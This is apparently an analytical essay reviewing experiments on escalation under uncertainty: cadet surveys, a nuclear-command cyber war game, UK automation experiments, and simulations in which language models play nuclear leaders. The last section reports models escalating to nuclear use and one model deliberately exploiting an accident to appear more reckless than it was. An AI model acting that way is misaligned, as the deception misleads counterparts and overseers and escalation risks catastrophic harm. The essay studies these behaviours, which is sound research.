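In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a scenario in which an attack on American forces in Somalia caused 12 casualties, four of them American soldiers. The six versions varied whether the attack was physical or digital and whether it came from Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Each cadet read one version and chose a response from a list that ran from doing nothing, through sanctions and cyberattacks, to a physical attack on a state.

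After a cyberattack, 40.7 per cent of the cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 per cent after a physical attack. Part of this gap comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock define escalation. They count bombing the insurgents as a proportional response to a physical attack, but as escalation after a cyberattack. A cadet who wanted to bomb them in either case would therefore be counted as escalating only after the cyberattack.

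Sukin and Hedgecock show that the cadets did not choose at random, but the cadets may still have had such fixed preferences. They did adjust to some extent, since those who read about a cyberattack were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose a cyber response.

The results on severity are easier to interpret. When Iran's army had attacked, 27 per cent of cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7 per cent did, although 71 per cent of cadets thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. When the insurgents had no named sponsor, 58 per cent of cadets guessed that some state was behind them, but only 8 per cent wanted to retaliate against that state. Explaining the reluctance to attack Iran, one cadet wrote that "we cannot necessarily prove this".

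A state that sabotaged an AI project through hired criminals might likewise escape most of the punishment, even if everyone suspected it. This restraint lowers the risk of war, but it also makes sabotage less risky for the state behind it. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that deniable attacks may be harder to deter for this reason.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in 2019 that the boundary between cyberattacks and physical force acts as a firebreak, a line that escalation tends not to cross. Most of the cadets did not cross it, but a substantial minority, about a third, were willing to answer a cyberattack with physical force.

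Cadets are more hawkish than civilians and have never commanded troops in the field. These cadets considered only one scenario, in which Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also knew for certain which group had attacked and were unsure only whether a state had ordered it, whereas the owner of a failed training run might not know whether an attack had occurred.

### A war game about nuclear command

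A survey respondent usually answers alone and quickly, but war-game players may argue with their teammates for hours. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of an invented nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong rival over a territory called Gray Region. The game had two crises, one more intense than the other. The organisers assigned each team at random to one of four conditions:

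- The team had a secret way into the rival's nuclear command network, and its own network had a weakness.
- It had a way in, and its own network had no weakness.
- It had no way in, and its own network had a weakness.
- It had neither a way in nor a weakness.

In this game, fear of a cyber weakness encouraged teams to let junior commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons, which makes an accidental war more likely. That fear created no immediate incentive to use the weapons first, unlike fear for the submarines in the earlier example of a false warning.

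Overconfidence was the greater danger. Access to a rival's network encouraged teams to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively and to put their own on alert. AI sabotage could have a similar effect if a government took other risks because it believed it could ruin a rival's training run.

With the teams divided evenly, each condition would have had about 29. Suppose one real cabinet in 20 would launch a nuclear attack in the same position. The chance that a group of 29 such cabinets contains none that would launch is

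0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23,

or 23 per cent. A game of this size could therefore easily miss a risk of nuclear war that no government should accept. There were also only two states in the game, so a team that found an intruder in its network had only one foreign government to suspect.

The format may also affect the results. *Evidence of the unthinkable* describes a survey experiment and a war game, SIGNAL, that tested whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses make escalation more likely. The weapons appeared to do so in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game. If the same holds for cyberattacks, the cadets' answers may overstate how readily officers would escalate after discussing the matter with colleagues.

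### Sabotage in exercises about superintelligence

There is much less published evidence from exercises about AI races. Abecassis saw sabotage slow both sides down in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. He had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He warns that this is "obviously a limited sample".

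Abecassis does not give the number of games. If he had seen ten and sabotage had failed to stop a project in all of them, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, because

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

In the earlier race example, even sabotage that wiped out a project had to succeed more than half the time to deter a government. Ten games would therefore be some evidence against MAIM, if they represented sabotage realistically. But the organisers of a tabletop exercise usually decide how much damage an attack does. If they assume that companies can restore saved copies of their models, sabotage will do little more than delay a project.

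The players' own choices depend less on such assumptions. They kept racing even though they expected sabotage. But they had no real money or lives at stake, and they may have felt that stopping would spoil an exercise about racing to superintelligence.

An experimental war game would deal with some of these problems by running the same crisis many times and changing one feature. The European Leadership Network has called on governments and funders to support more games of this kind on AI and nuclear risk. It cites a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on adding AI to nuclear command systems, though that exercise was not designed as an experiment.

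### Threats that a machine would carry out

In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz warned in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could make a nuclear threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a computer. A leader may back down at the last moment because nuclear war would be suicidal, but a computer will launch anyway unless its programmers have made it account for that risk. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state might use automation to protect a conquest, not just to retaliate, as the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to do.

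They base this on three experiments in Britain, which they described in January in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin controls the launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically when it detects a NATO attack.

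| Date | Participants | Design |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 British citizens | Each read one version, which stressed that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 British citizens | Each read one version, without that emphasis |
| October 2024 | 117 members of parliament | Each read both versions, in random order |

In the first experiment, automation raised people's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft against the Russian troops rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Support for using them was still between 42 and 47 per cent in the two versions. Schwartz and Horowitz found at least some evidence for their theory in all three experiments, but describe that evidence as "somewhat inconsistent".

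In each scenario, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, they had also confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to consider that Putin might be bluffing, so the effect might be smaller in practice. The members of parliament also saw both versions, so they could have guessed what the researchers were testing.

Automation would do little to deter secret sabotage, because it makes retaliation more certain only after the system determines that someone has crossed a red line. NATO missiles over Estonia would be easy to recognise, but a system meant to punish sabotage would first have to establish who was responsible. If it identified the wrong state, no official could reconsider the decision to retaliate.

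### Language models as leaders

In a 2024 war game, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, which in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

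Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

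At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent of those with one, mostly by escalating much further. Only some scenarios had deadlines, however, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

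Payne also included accidents, which are more relevant to secret attacks. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a harsher one. The program told only the model that had acted that this was an accident. Some models then exploited the accident. In one case, Gemini reasoned that its rival now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use this to secure its gains. A government whose AI agent attacked a rival without orders might likewise decide that it was better off not explaining the mistake.

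The rules of the game probably explain some of the aggression. Territory shifts towards the side that takes the more forceful action, and a large enough lead wins the game. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so one side could start such a war and still win. Under real mutual assured destruction, a secure second strike would prevent that victory. Payne also told the models that one of the leaders had a high tolerance for risk.

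Jensen and colleagues used a much simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers produced 9,514 versions by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each version five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and chose to make nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

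Payne's figure is a share of games and Jensen's a share of single answers, which accounts for some of the difference between them. A typical game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47,

or 47 per cent. The remaining gap up to 95 per cent must come from something else, such as the scoring, the different models or the way a long crisis builds up.

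The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer on all five attempts for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. On average, models chose nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

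Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear states, including Russia, as having said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz do not include Russia. Officials may still use language models to prepare assessments and options, and an official who asks a model only once would not know that asking again might produce a very different recommendation. The simulations are useful evidence about this risk for the models tested.

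Simulations with AI models are weak evidence about what governments would do. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same test to human officials, so nobody knows whether officials would have threatened nuclear war more or less often than the models did. A model also has no country to lose and no generals to overrule it. Its choices can change with a deadline, the name of a country or the language it uses, so the escalation rate in one simulation cannot be used to estimate the rate in a real crisis.

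### Different kinds of doubt

These studies each involved a different kind of uncertainty, and only Hedgecock and Sukin's 2023 survey varied how sure investigators were about the culprit. The cadets were unsure whether a state backed the insurgents. Teams in the war game had to judge what a cyber weakness would mean in a nuclear crisis, and the British respondents had to judge whether Putin would carry out his threat. In Payne's simulations, it was unclear whether a rival's move was deliberate. Findings about one kind of uncertainty may not apply to the others.

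The results of surveys and war games with human participants partly agree that people limit the severity of their responses. Most cadets did not want to attack a suspected sponsor, and fear of a cyber weakness did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons early. But most cadets still wanted some military response in every version of their scenario, and players in the superintelligence exercises kept sabotaging each other.

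In the nuclear war game, the main danger came from confidence in a cyber weapon, whereas many theories treat uncertainty as the main threat. Confidence in attribution could be dangerous for the same reason. Payne's models, which used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, differed most sharply from the human participants, but the models' scoring system rewarded escalation.

In an experiment closer to AI sabotage, researchers would ask officials about a failed training run that killed nobody and came to light months later. Each official would read that investigators were 50, 70 or 90 per cent sure of the culprit, and that the suspect was a nuclear-armed rival, an ally or an AI agent acting without orders. Testing all nine combinations with 100 officials each would require 900 participants, almost eight times the 117 members of parliament in Schwartz and Horowitz's study.
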